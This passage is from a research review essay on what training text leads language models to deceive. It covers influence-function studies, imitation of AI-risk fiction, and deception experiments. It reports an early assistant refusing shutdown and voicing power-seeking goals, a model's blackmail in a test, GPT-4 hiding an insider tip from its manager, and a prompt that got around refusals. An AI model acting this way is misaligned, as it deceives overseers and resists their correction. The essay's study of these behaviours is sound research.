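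This worked only because the models also trained on other functions that came with examples. Learning to predict the text of an instruction did not by itself teach them to carry it out. The models could learn the connection between code and behavior either before or after they saw the new functions. Code worked better than an English description of the same function. The models were less reliable when they had learned the instructions in training than when they had them in the prompt.

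Ordinary pretraining text contains many such pairs, for example in textbooks that state a rule and then apply it. If the result extends to social behavior, a model could learn to apply a manipulation manual that has no examples, because its training text includes other advice about people with examples. Cook and colleagues did not test anything like this.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied how single facts and worked examples combine. They invented a world of 64 objects and 8 relations, each leading from one object to another. They trained a small model on every individual step but included only some of those steps in longer chains, then tested it on chains containing steps that had appeared only alone. A mixture of single steps and full chains worked better than either by itself. When the chains were longer, the best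 mixture generally had a larger share of single steps, because each chain used more of the training budget and still left some steps out. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that removing primitive facts hurt performance.

Some researchers instead use "procedural data" to mean meaningless sequences that a simple rule generates, such as strings of nested brackets. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, found that different rules improved different skills in very small models. Training on nested brackets, for example, helped a model find one item in a long sequence. The benefits often lay in the attention layers, which Ruis and colleagues had to leave out of their influence scores.

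### Hard problems and connecting words

The best evidence on which kinds of text help larger models comes from fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applied influence functions to 17,000 problems with long reasoning traces written by the model DeepSeek-R1. Hard problems in both mathematics and coding had the most influence on mathematical reasoning. Coding benefited most from hard mathematics problems and easy coding problems. The researchers suggest that mathematics supplies the logic, while simple programs show structure and syntax more clearly.

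They tested this by replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers out of 30. Accuracy on a coding benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The opposite replacement also raised the AIME score, to 13%, and the gains were smaller for a model with 14 billion parameters. The evidence that hard problems teach more transferable reasoning is therefore suggestive at best.

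The researchers also scored individual tokens. In mathematics, the most influential ones were often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "therefore". In coding, they were headings, function definitions and other markers of structure. A model could learn from such tokens when to check a step or change its approach, or it could just learn DeepSeek-R1's style.

In one retraining experiment, researchers removed the passages in which a trace looks for another approach after reaching the right answer. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.2% to 73.8%, and coding accuracy also fell. This suggests that these passages do more than set the style, although having less text to learn from may account for some of the loss.

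### Memory and reasoning in one answer

Some tasks depend on memory much more than others. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted how often phrases from a question and its answer appeared together in the pretraining data, then checked whether a model gave higher probability to answers whose phrases appeared together more often. The relationship was strongest for trivia questions, with a correlation above 0.35, and it grew as the models got larger. It was weaker for exam questions that need reasoning and was not significant for grade-school mathematics.

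One would expect this contrast if models relied on retrieval for facts but not for reasoning. But the mathematics result comes mostly from Pythia, an older family of models that got fewer than 5% of these problems right, so it provides little evidence about how a competent model solves them.

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) disturbed a model's memory and its written reasoning separately, using only questions the model could already answer correctly. To disturb its memory, they fine-tuned it to associate a question with a particular wrong answer. To disturb its reasoning, they added a misleading remark to the trace it had written, such as a claim that a reliable expert favors answer B. They counted how often the model gave the planted answer. They also did both at once, with each disturbance pointing to a different wrong answer.

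The results for 400 open-ended questions were:

| Model | Training method | Memory disturbed: gave planted answer | Reasoning disturbed: gave suggested answer | Both disturbed: followed memory | Both disturbed: followed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | Distillation | 32.0% | 56.3% | 18.1% | 45.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 29.2% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 12.1% |
| Phi4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 9.5% | 35.2% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
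| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 17.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Distillation trains a model to imitate the traces and answers of a stronger one. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that distillation encourages the model to memorize answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching correct answers through its own attempts. The planted memories did affect the distilled models more. But the models differ in their base model and training data too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

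A more direct test gave mixed results. The researchers further trained two distilled models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions. When tested with both the planted memory and the misleading remark, R1-Llama-8B followed the planted memory 26.2% of the time, down from 38.1% before the training, but R1-Qwen-7B followed it 23.1% of the time, up from 5.9%. R1-Qwen-7B also became much less likely to accept the misleading remark, which may have allowed the planted memory to determine more of its answers.

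The reasoning measure is also ambiguous. The researchers treat resistance to the misleading remark as a sign of strong reasoning, but a model that ignored its written reasoning would resist the remark too.

Tracking an answer as it develops gives the clearest evidence that both processes can contribute to it. The researchers stopped the models after each step of a trace and measured which answer they favored. In some cases, the models favored the planted answer at first but less so as the reasoning continued, while in others they favored it throughout. Sometimes the trace defended the planted answer. Before the fine-tuning, one model had correctly placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the matrix of the mitochondrion. Afterward, it wrote several paragraphs arguing for the space between the membranes. A detailed reasoning trace can therefore accompany an answer that came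 from memory.

Even arithmetic is hard to classify as either procedure or recall. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's weights that were most active when it recited memorized text. This damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts but largely spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in the prompt. In their explanation, arithmetic got worse because it relies on specialized parts of the weights that few other tasks use. They don't conclude that the model had memorized each sum.

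Procedure and retrieval are therefore better seen as two ends of a range, and one output can draw on both. For example, the bookkeeping model might infer that the manager hasn't seen the overnight log, then reassure her with a stock phrase learned from thousands of office emails. A single influence score for the whole reply wouldn't separate the training text behind the plan from the training text behind the wording.

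## The view that models imitate stories and warnings about AI

A language model's training data includes many texts in which machines misbehave. In science fiction, a computer that learns its crew plans to disconnect it will often plead, stall or fight back. Essays about AI risk explain why a machine with almost any goal might resist shutdown, gather resources and hide its abilities until nobody could stop it. According to the imitation view, when a prompt resembles the start of such a text, the model writes what usually comes next.

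On this view, the people who wrote the stories and essays have already supplied the motives and the reasoning, so the model needs neither a wish to survive nor the ability to work out that lying would help it survive. That would explain why a chatbot might object to being shut down even when it has no way to prevent it. It would also explain why this behavior appears in safety tests, since a scenario in which engineers tell an AI system that they are about to replace it resembles the opening of a science-fiction story. In 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for a model's blackmail in a test (The Next Web, 2026), though according to Silicon Canals the company's research did not isolate fiction as the cause.

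If the view is correct, such outputs should be traceable to texts about AI. The main evidence that they are is an early result from Grosse and colleagues, who in 2023 traced examples of role-playing in models of up to 52 billion parameters to such texts.

### Three replies from an early assistant

The researchers chose three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant spoke like a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. The assistant spoke this way in many situations, though it often added that what it had written was unrealistic or unethical.

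Anthropic had fine-tuned the assistant, but Grosse and colleagues traced its replies through smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores therefore estimate which texts made a reply more likely before fine-tuning, and can't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply instead of another. The researchers are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized model, because the influential texts changed so much with model size.

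### Refusing to consent to a shutdown

In one exchange, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to a shutdown. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible. These ten training texts had the most influence on the reply in the model with 52 billion parameters (52B):

| Rank | Training text | Possible connection with the reply |
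|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which HAL, a ship's computer, counts down to an engine firing | HAL enjoys working with people and is sorry that they are leaving |
| 2 | A man dying of thirst in a desert faces a snake | Survival |
| 3 | A circle, a triangle and a square discuss beings who live on a line | What it takes for something to exist |
| 4 | A hostile commentary on a US intelligence report about jihadism | The phrase "dependence on the continuation of" |
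| 5 | A chatbot's file of stock answers | A machine answers questions about its feelings, mostly by denying that it has any |
| 6 | An alien tells a human that its kind may wipe out humanity | The phrase "continue existing" |
| 7 | A home AI freezes its owner's bank cards and won't unlock the door | A machine defies a person |
| 8 | A car dealer tries to recover a truck after the payment falls through | None obvious |
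| 9 | Internet commenters question a visiting race of machines | One commenter mentions its "continued function" |
| 10 | An argument that the law can't force anyone to donate bone marrow or continue a pregnancy | Refusing consent |

Grosse and colleagues describe the influential texts for this query as largely science fiction in which an AI acts like a human, often with some desire to preserve itself. But only three of the ten are fiction or role-play about artificial minds, and none shows a machine refusing to let people switch it off. HAL, famous for killing astronauts who planned to disconnect it, only asks in this scene from the sequel why the crew has to leave.

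Shared wording may explain some of the other texts. The assistant says that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment", which is probably why the commentary on jihadism ranks fourth. Shared wording seems to explain the whole list for the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters (810M). Its top texts include a history of the Anglican Church in America after the Revolution and a news report about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing".

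The larger model also connected the texts with the reply by meaning. The researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the most influential English texts affected the translations. Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk about the research, said that the effect was close to zero in the smallest model but as strong in the largest as it was on the English original. Shared English words can't explain the strong effect in the largest model.

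### Paperclips and superintelligence

In another exchange, the user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and adds, "Let's think like a superintelligent goal-directed agent." The assistant proposes building a huge automated factory, defending it from any attempt to shut down production, and continuing until resources run out. This closely follows the "paperclip maximizer", a well-known thought experiment in which a powerful AI pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything people value.

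The five most influential texts for the 52B model were:

1. an essay about a computer game in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips
2. part of a philosophy paper arguing that we may be living in a computer simulation
3. an interview about using technology to abolish suffering
4. an article on whether machines might become self-aware
5. an essay on why AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power

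Only the first and last texts discuss paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, also wrote the simulation paper, so the model may have associated the prompt with a circle of writers and their interests. Grosse said the top 20 texts were all things like posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and that many mentioned the paperclip maximizer.

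The article on self-awareness warns that an AI might conceal its true capabilities until it had protected itself against human intervention. Its influence score was only 0.075, so one more copy of the article would make the whole reply about 8% more likely. The most influential text for the 810M model was little more than the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

In the remaining exchange, the user asks, "What are your goals?" The assistant answers that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible and defend itself against humans. For the 52B model, nearly all the top texts were again articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would want to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. For the 810M model, the top text was jumbled text about the video game Minecraft, in which players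 gather resources, survive and defend themselves against hostile players.

The researchers also recalculated the scores for this reply using only a third of the network's layers at a time. The upper third gave higher scores to a business text about organizations that "survive and thrive", a phrase that also appears in the reply. The middle third gave higher scores to the article about the coffee robot. So even within the largest model, the influence came partly from matching phrases and partly from matching ideas.

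### The argument from simplicity

Grosse and colleagues consider a wide range of explanations for these replies. The model might stitch phrases together without regard to their meaning. It might simulate an agent in great psychological detail, or work out how best to achieve that agent's goals. Or it might have learned how certain kinds of agents tend to behave without learning why.

They argue that if the model had planned its replies, training texts about complex plans should have ranked highly, but they saw none that did. The texts that ranked highly contained examples or descriptions of similar behavior. They see no need to suppose that the model was also planning, since imitation is enough to explain the replies.

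They call this weak evidence because a model might learn to plan from so many texts that none of them contributes enough to rank highly. The search would then find stories and essays about AI at the top whether or not the model was planning.

How much the missing plans matter depends on whether influence scores can find the sources of a general skill. They can for some mathematics. In the same study, the top text for a word problem about selling clips was a worked solution to a trigonometry problem, and Ruis and colleagues found the slope formula near the top of many of their rankings. Plans may be harder to trace, because a slope calculation looks much the same wherever it appears, while recipes, military histories and chess commentaries all contain plans but have little else in common. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss some changes during training, such as the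 formation of complex circuits in the network, and a general ability to plan could easily depend on such circuits.

The replies were also a poor test of planning. Refusing consent takes no plan. The paperclip reply is a plan, but a generic one, and the user had told the assistant what kind of agent to think like. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues more generally that if a goal supplied by the prompt or by training already explains a behavior, the behavior isn't evidence that the model has a further goal of its own.

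Some of the best evidence for imitation is a remark in Grosse's talk. He called the word "paperclips" tainted because asking the same question about staplers doesn't produce this sort of response. Seizing resources and defending the factory would be just as useful for making staplers, so a model applying a general strategy should have proposed them in both cases. Grosse gave no numbers, and an anecdote about one early assistant can't support a strong conclusion. But changing a word in the prompt tests imitation more directly than looking for plans in a ranking.

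The assistant's answers about itself also support this view. When a user asked for its "objective function", it said it had no ulterior motives and existed to help people. When a user asked for its goals, it said it wanted power. These questions mean nearly the same thing. An assistant that continues whatever kind of text the question resembles could easily give both answers, but it's hard to see why one with a stable hidden goal would deny it in one conversation and announce it in another.

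### Script, description or theme

Even if the replies are imitation, it isn't obvious what the model was imitating, though recitation of particular sentences is the least likely answer. Grosse and colleagues looked for near-identical sentences among training texts that shared many words with the queries, and found none. They also checked that their method could detect recitation by tracing six famous passages, including the first line of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address. The top-ranked texts always contained the passage.

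This is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model copied a script and changed the details. A reply might take its plot from a story about a ship's computer but share few words with it, so a keyword filter could discard the story before anyone calculated its score. The unfiltered search could have found the story, but covered only a fraction of the training data.

The texts at the top of the shutdown ranking don't contain such a script. Nobody asks the man in the desert for consent, and he refuses nothing. He decides to face his end bravely, then finds a bottle of wiper fluid in his pocket and drinks some. If the model had followed the HAL scene, it would have asked for an explanation and carried on with its task. These texts and the reply share the theme of facing an end and wanting to go on. Grosse suggested that the model had drawn on an abstract notion of survival instinct.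 If so, it could have learned that notion from text about people and animals, and removing every story about AI from the training data would not remove it.

The texts that influenced the paperclip and goals replies are mostly descriptions. The article about the coffee robot explains what a machine would do and why, but doesn't depict a conversation with one. To produce the assistant's reply from it, a model has to turn a claim about machines in general into a first-person statement. Cook and colleagues showed that models can sometimes carry out a described procedure without having seen examples. If a model did the same with an essay on AI risk, calling it "imitation" would be misleading, because the essay describes a strategy that would serve almost any goal. The staplers remark suggests that this assistant had learned something narrower.

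The texts may also have influenced what the assistant talked about and had little to do with its misbehavior. Grosse and colleagues also traced a reply in which the assistant behaves well, calling a user's proposal that it alternate between being slightly harmful and slightly unhelpful a terrible idea. The top text for the 52B model is about designing AI systems that avoid causing damage, and two more of the top six discuss the aims and risks of advanced AI. So texts about AI risk ranked highly even when the assistant turned down a harmful suggestion. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar problem with much simpler outputs, where the top-ranked sentences were usually relevant but often lacked the property under study.

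To find out which features of a text matter, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts for some factual queries and measured how the influence changed with each edit. For a query about a made-up president called Zorald Pfaff, rewording a sentence about him made little difference, but putting his name before his office removed most of the sentence's influence. Researchers could edit the HAL scene in the same way, so that HAL objects, HAL agrees, or a human sailor takes HAL's place. If imitation of a script explains the shutdown reply, the version in which the computer hears about a shutdown and then refuses should have the most influence. Grosse and colleagues didn't report a test like this for the role-playing replies.

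The researchers also paid outside readers to describe the influential texts for seven queries, but not for any of the three in which the assistant plays a misaligned AI. For those three, the researchers relied on their own judgment that the texts show imitation.

### None of the replies is a lie

In these exchanges, the assistant openly says that it doesn't want to be shut down, describes its plan for the factory and says that it wants power. An AI trying to deceive people would presumably hide all of this, so the study bears on deception only indirectly. It shows that text about dangerous machines can affect how a model talks about itself, and some of that text describes deceit. In the story that ranks seventh for the shutdown reply, a home AI has emailed its owner's manager to say, falsely, that the owner's grandmother has died, but nothing in the assistant's reply resembles this.

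The full set of queries does include a false answer. A user claims to have a rare condition that makes him read every statement as its opposite, and asks for false information to compensate. The assistant names Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. This isn't deception either, because the user asked for a falsehood and knew he was getting one.

A model could also learn to lie from text that has nothing to do with AI. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) suggests that one source could be the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. These emails make up about 0.16% of the Pile, a text collection used to train many language models. The paper proposes this idea for research and does not trace any model's lying to the emails.

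Few stories about computers contain a scene like the one in which the bookkeeping model hid its blank invoices from the manager, but people have been covering up mistakes at work, and writing about it, for centuries. Supporters of the imitation view can explain the model's reply by including stories about human liars among those it imitates. But the more kinds of story they include, the harder it becomes to tell imitation from a general procedure for deceiving, because a model would learn that procedure from the same wide range of examples.

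### The closest later studies

No later study appears to have ranked training documents by their influence on a deceptive output. Researchers have improved the tracing methods considerably but applied them to other kinds of output. Chang and colleagues, for example, traced facts. Coalson, Bae and colleagues traced toxic language. They found standard influence functions ineffective at identifying the harmful training records, so they developed a version that scores individual tokens.

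*Concept Influence* (2026) comes somewhat closer, ranking fine-tuning examples by their effect on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers warn that standard influence functions often favor texts that share words with the query over texts that cause the behavior. This is a particular concern for the shutdown ranking because several of its texts repeat the assistant's phrases.

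The most relevant experiment is by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, who studied emergent misalignment. This is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were misaligned. Then they ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and trained again:

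| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The method avoids one weakness of the role-playing study. Grosse and colleagues traced a single reply, so a text could score highly just by sharing the reply's subject. Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and gave the aligned and misaligned ones opposite signs. What both kinds of answer shared, such as their topic or the habit of giving advice, largely canceled out, so the scores reflected the misalignment.

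Their results also suggest that reading a text is a poor way to judge its influence. When they removed the 20% of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful, the share of misaligned answers didn't change significantly. An essay about a scheming AI could likewise look like the obvious source of a model's scheming but have little to do with it. However, Paulo and colleagues ranked only fine-tuning examples, all of them bad advice to people, so their experiment doesn't show how much the stories about machines in a model's pretraining data influence it.

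## The view that deception is a general procedure applied to new cases

People lie to bosses, customers, opponents and friends, and they write about it in many kinds of text. A model trained on this text might have learned what the lies have in common rather than any particular story. On this view, a model deceives much as it calculates a slope, by applying a general method to the case in the prompt.

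The method would have roughly four steps. Here is how they would apply to the bookkeeping model that blanked out forty invoices, and the kinds of ordinary writing that show them:

| Step | In the bookkeeping case | Text that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Track what the other person knows | The manager hasn't seen the overnight log | Gossip, where it matters who has heard what |
| Compare outcomes | A confession brings trouble and a reassurance doesn't | Negotiations, commentary on poker and other games |
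| Choose what to disclose | The job finished, but nothing about blank invoices | Legal disputes over what a seller had to tell a buyer |
| Stay consistent | The same account if she asks again | Fraud reports and cross-examinations, which often turn on a contradiction |

Deception is hard without the first step. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that an agent can't deliberately cause a false belief unless it understands that others can hold one. The last step matters because most deception takes more than one sentence. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes deception in social settings as keeping up a coherent front throughout an interaction.

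The view is plausible because these steps are hardly specific to deception. A doctor with bad news also has to consider what the patient already knows, what will happen if she says it now, and how much to say. A model could therefore learn nearly the whole method from honest writing, then use it to produce a false belief instead of a true one. Removing every story about AI from the training data would then leave the method intact. The influence might also be spread across too many documents for any one of them to rank highly, as Grosse and colleagues said of planning.

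### How far the comparison with arithmetic goes

If deception works like the slope questions, the same documents should help a model tell very different lies. But worked solutions for slopes all show much the same method, while people can mislead by denial, vagueness, changing the subject or saying something true that gives the wrong impression. Texts that show these may have little in common, even if a model learns to do all of them. A model might also deceive using a collection of small methods rather than a single one.

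Arithmetic also has answers that anyone can check, so developers can reward a model for getting 19 when it subtracts 28 from 47. A lie works only if a particular listener believes it. Researchers can search the training data for "47 − 28 = 19", but they can't search for a lie in the same way, because thousands of different sentences would have reassured the manager.

The comparison with slope questions is weakest on motive, because the procedure view explains how a model deceives but not why. A model asked for a slope has been given its goal. The question "How did the job go?" doesn't call for a false answer, so even a model with an excellent method for deceiving needs some reason to use it. That reason could come from the prompt, from rewards in post-training or from the character the model is playing.

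### Knowing how to deceive and tending to do it

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) reports the best-known early experiments on the ability to deceive. In one task, a burglar asks the model which room contains an extremely expensive item. The model is told that it wants to stop the burglar from stealing the item, and must say which room it would point out. In another task, the model must decide which of two boxes to label as containing the item.

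A harder version adds that the burglar has heard about the planned trick. He will now do the opposite of what the model suggests, so the way to mislead him is to tell the truth. These are the shares of answers that would have fooled the burglar:

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 89.6% | 98.3% | not tested |
| Boxes | 97.9% | 100% | not tested |
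| Rooms, burglar expects a trick | 5.8% | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Boxes, burglar expects a trick | 3.3% | 62.1% | 72.9% |

On the harder tasks, ChatGPT scored far below the 50% or so that guessing would have given, apparently because it treated them like the easier ones. That looks more like a stock response to burglars than a method that accounts for what the burglar believes. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the rooms but did much better when it wrote out its reasoning, as expected if it had a method that needed several steps. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

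Hagendorff wrote the tasks by hand to keep them out of the training data and had GPT-4 generate 120 variants of each. But he based their structure on well-known psychology tests, including one about a burglar, so the training data could still have included the plot. He suggests that models learn to deceive from patterns in the training data's descriptions of deception, which is compatible with either view. *Understanding Large Language Models* says it is still unclear whether the improvement over earlier models came from model size, memorizing larger datasets or newer training methods.

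To measure how often a model deceives when nobody gives it a reason to, Hagendorff removed the burglar and the goal, leaving someone who just wants to look at the item. GPT-4 pointed out the wrong room in 0.4% of cases and mislabeled the boxes in 22.9%. When he added a passage asking it to imagine that it had rivals and explain how it might outmaneuver them, ethically or not, the figures rose to 59.6% and 90.8%. The model's ability to deceive was presumably the same throughout, but how often it deceived depended heavily on the prompt. The added passage also used tricks to get around the model's refusals, so the higher figures don't describe its ordinary behavior.

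Even a model's ability to track beliefs may depend partly on familiar wording. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on stories in which a character holds a true or a false belief. The models were less reliable when a false belief came without an explicit mental-state word, such as "thinks", or when a true belief came with one. They may have learned that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. A model could pass many such tests by using this cue, but the cue would not help it in a situation that nobody had described in the usual terms.

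### Lying as a snail

One way to look for a general procedure is to change the details of a familiar scenario. *The Secret Agenda* adapts the board game *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to two parties and some hide their allegiance. Each model received an invented transcript of the first rounds, in which it was secretly the Fascist Leader. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and all 38 models lied at least once.

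The researchers also renamed the parties Snails and Slugs. All six models they tested on this version lied at least once, and Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be a Snail although it was the "Slugmaster". So the lies don't depend on recalling text about fascists. But the rules and plot stayed the same, and a model that had read about the board game could have reused what it had read. Lying at least once is also an easy standard to meet, and the number of trials per model varied from 2 to 30.

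If models compare outcomes before they deceive, their deception should help them win. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, examined 1,100 games of *Among Us* in which models played crew members and hidden impostors. The models deceived mainly through evasion and seldom told outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning. They could be using a general method badly, or imitating the way accused people usually talk. An earlier study of a similar game, *Hoodwinked*, was more favorable to the procedure view. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), that study found that stronger models deceived more effectively, mostly because they argued more persuasively.

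### The training text behind social reasoning

Games like these don't show which training text a model learned from. The closest attribution study is *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). It covers social reasoning, the ability to work out what people believe, feel and intend. The first step of deception depends on this ability.

The researchers used OLMo 3 7B, whose training data is public. They sorted the web pages and PDFs in that data into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with Chang and colleagues' gradient method. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores within each category.

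They did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge requires reasoning about science. The other two come from MMLU, a large collection of exams, and test knowledge of the social sciences and of STEM subjects.

SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 categories correlated only weakly with the patterns for the other three tests (0.06 to 0.22), while those three correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. (The researchers also give a range of 0.76 to 0.86, but only the wider one fits their other statistics.) Knowledge of social science therefore depended on much the same kinds of text as science and mathematics did, while reasoning about people depended on different kinds.

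Technical documentation was the most influential format for the other three tests. For SocialIQA it was customer support, and the top category was customer support about literature, which was made up of short book-club questions and answers. Chakraborty told Ai2, for *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), that the influential categories were rich in dialogue and in social and emotional language. But half of the top 20 were longer expository text, such as guides and manuals. The creative writing format had almost no effect in either direction, which gives little support to the idea that fiction is the main source of a model's understanding of people.

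The book-club category contains only about 34,000 of the roughly 1.1 billion documents the researchers sorted. Since they averaged the scores, its high rank means a typical document in it is unusually helpful for SocialIQA, but the category as a whole may have contributed very little.

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training that tries to make a model forget chosen documents without losing its general abilities. For each topic, they compared the effect of unlearning the most influential documents with that of unlearning random documents on the same topic. The published version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median difference over 72 comparisons per test:

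| Test | Extra accuracy lost, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores therefore identified text that mattered for SocialIQA, though the effect was small. For science reasoning, unlearning the documents scored as influential hurt performance slightly less than unlearning random ones.

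### From understanding people to deceiving them

None of these tests requires the model to mislead anyone, though some of the additional tests come closer. The model correctly answered 43% of questions about what the parties to a negotiation wanted or believed, where guessing would get 20%. On another test, it was right 68.5% of the time about what a character knew but only 49.3% of the time about what the character would do, which is no better than guessing. A model of this size may thus be able to work out what another person knows, which is the first step of deception, but fail to predict how that person will react.

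Another unlearning experiment had a larger effect. Making the model forget text about social life lowered its accuracy on hints, social blunders and "strange stories" by about 24 points, while forgetting text about science made almost no difference. But forgetting text about social life had no clear effect on questions about simple false beliefs, which are the most relevant to deception. Social life also had only middling influence scores for these tests, and across all topics the scores didn't predict which ones would lower accuracy the most when forgotten.

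Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the removed behavior can return after training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

The results also don't show whether models learn a procedure or a script. Matlin and colleagues combined all the questions in a test before scoring the documents, so we can't see whether the same documents help with many different questions, which was the best evidence for procedures in mathematics. A forum where people ask for advice about their families could teach a model general lessons about what people want, or it could supply ready-made replies to particular situations. The study's categories also leave out the collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, which may well contain much of the text that supports science reasoning.

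The study establishes that reasoning about people can have its own sources in ordinary human exchanges. The procedure view requires this, but the finding is far from showing that deception draws on the same text.

### An insider tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested GPT-4 in a scenario that gave it a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. It played an AI investment manager at a struggling firm. GPT-4 received an insider tip about a merger, traded on it, and then hid the tip when reporting to its manager. Telling the model more firmly not to trade on such information substantially changed how often it did so.

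The experiment became famous because the model concealed the tip without being told to. A model with a general method for deceiving would do this, but so would a model that continued the usual story about insider trading, in which the trader rarely confesses.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a September 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario to separate such explanations. He used two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, so he could read the probabilities of both answers before the model gave either. He measured a model's preference for concealment as the false answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. If the truthful answer has a probability of 0.5 and the false one 0.3, the preference is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%.

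Two preliminary experiments show why he didn't simply count lies. In the first, the model saw ten numbered options and had to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. Every run had the same text up to that question, and the state of these models depends only on the text so far, so the runs can't have contained different secret choices. A changed answer therefore wasn't a lie about an earlier choice. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they can stay consistent with a secret choice when there is one.

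In the second experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a twenty-line equipment log, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Models usually pick each word partly at random, according to its probability, so they sometimes gave the false answer even though the true one was more likely. Where the settings allowed false answers, about one in five answers was false, and someone reading only the transcript could have mistaken these for lies.

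### What the manager already knows

Shkolnikov then returned to the trader scenario. The model has traded on the tip, and its manager, Amy, is about to ask about the trade. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what the model reports about the trade's origin. In the other, she has already seen the message containing the tip. The model's answer doesn't affect its profits in either version.

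If the model is trying to mislead Amy, it should be more inclined to conceal the tip when she doesn't know about it. It was, but by an amount that depended on how he phrased the question:

| Question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing means answering "no" (did inside information reach you?) | 59 points | 25 points |
| Concealing means answering "yes" (was the merger unknown to you?) | 8 points | 1 point |
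| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

This is direct evidence that what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a false answer. But the phrasing mattered so much that the averages mean little by themselves. The experiment also doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. The sentence saying that Amy knows about the tip also repeats that the model received it, which could make the truthful answer more likely whoever the recipient is.

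A follow-up varied how complete Amy's record was and whether she would read the report. This was a good test because, if a model reasons about misleading her, what she knows should affect its behavior only if she will read the report. But the partial-record condition didn't work as intended, and the results don't establish that a change in Amy's beliefs explains the original effect.

The models' response to incentives was harder still to interpret. Shkolnikov told the trader to maximize its returns, then made concealment either protect its gains or forfeit them. A trader following that instruction should conceal less when concealment loses money. But the instruction made Gemma conceal more in both cases, by 12 points when concealment protected gains and 3 when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Perhaps the models associate profit-hungry traders with secrecy whether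 or not it is profitable. But they often failed questions checking whether they understood the payoffs, so they may just have lost track of which answer would cost money.

He also tried to separate the trader's interests from the model's by explaining in the prompt that the trader was fictional and that the model had its own experimental score. The trader's interests and the model's score both affected the answers, but the score had more effect, about 6 points against 1 for Gemma and 11 against 3 for Qwen. This comparison has the same problem with the payoffs, and nobody knows how much weight a model gives an imaginary point compared with an imaginary fortune.

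### A script with branches

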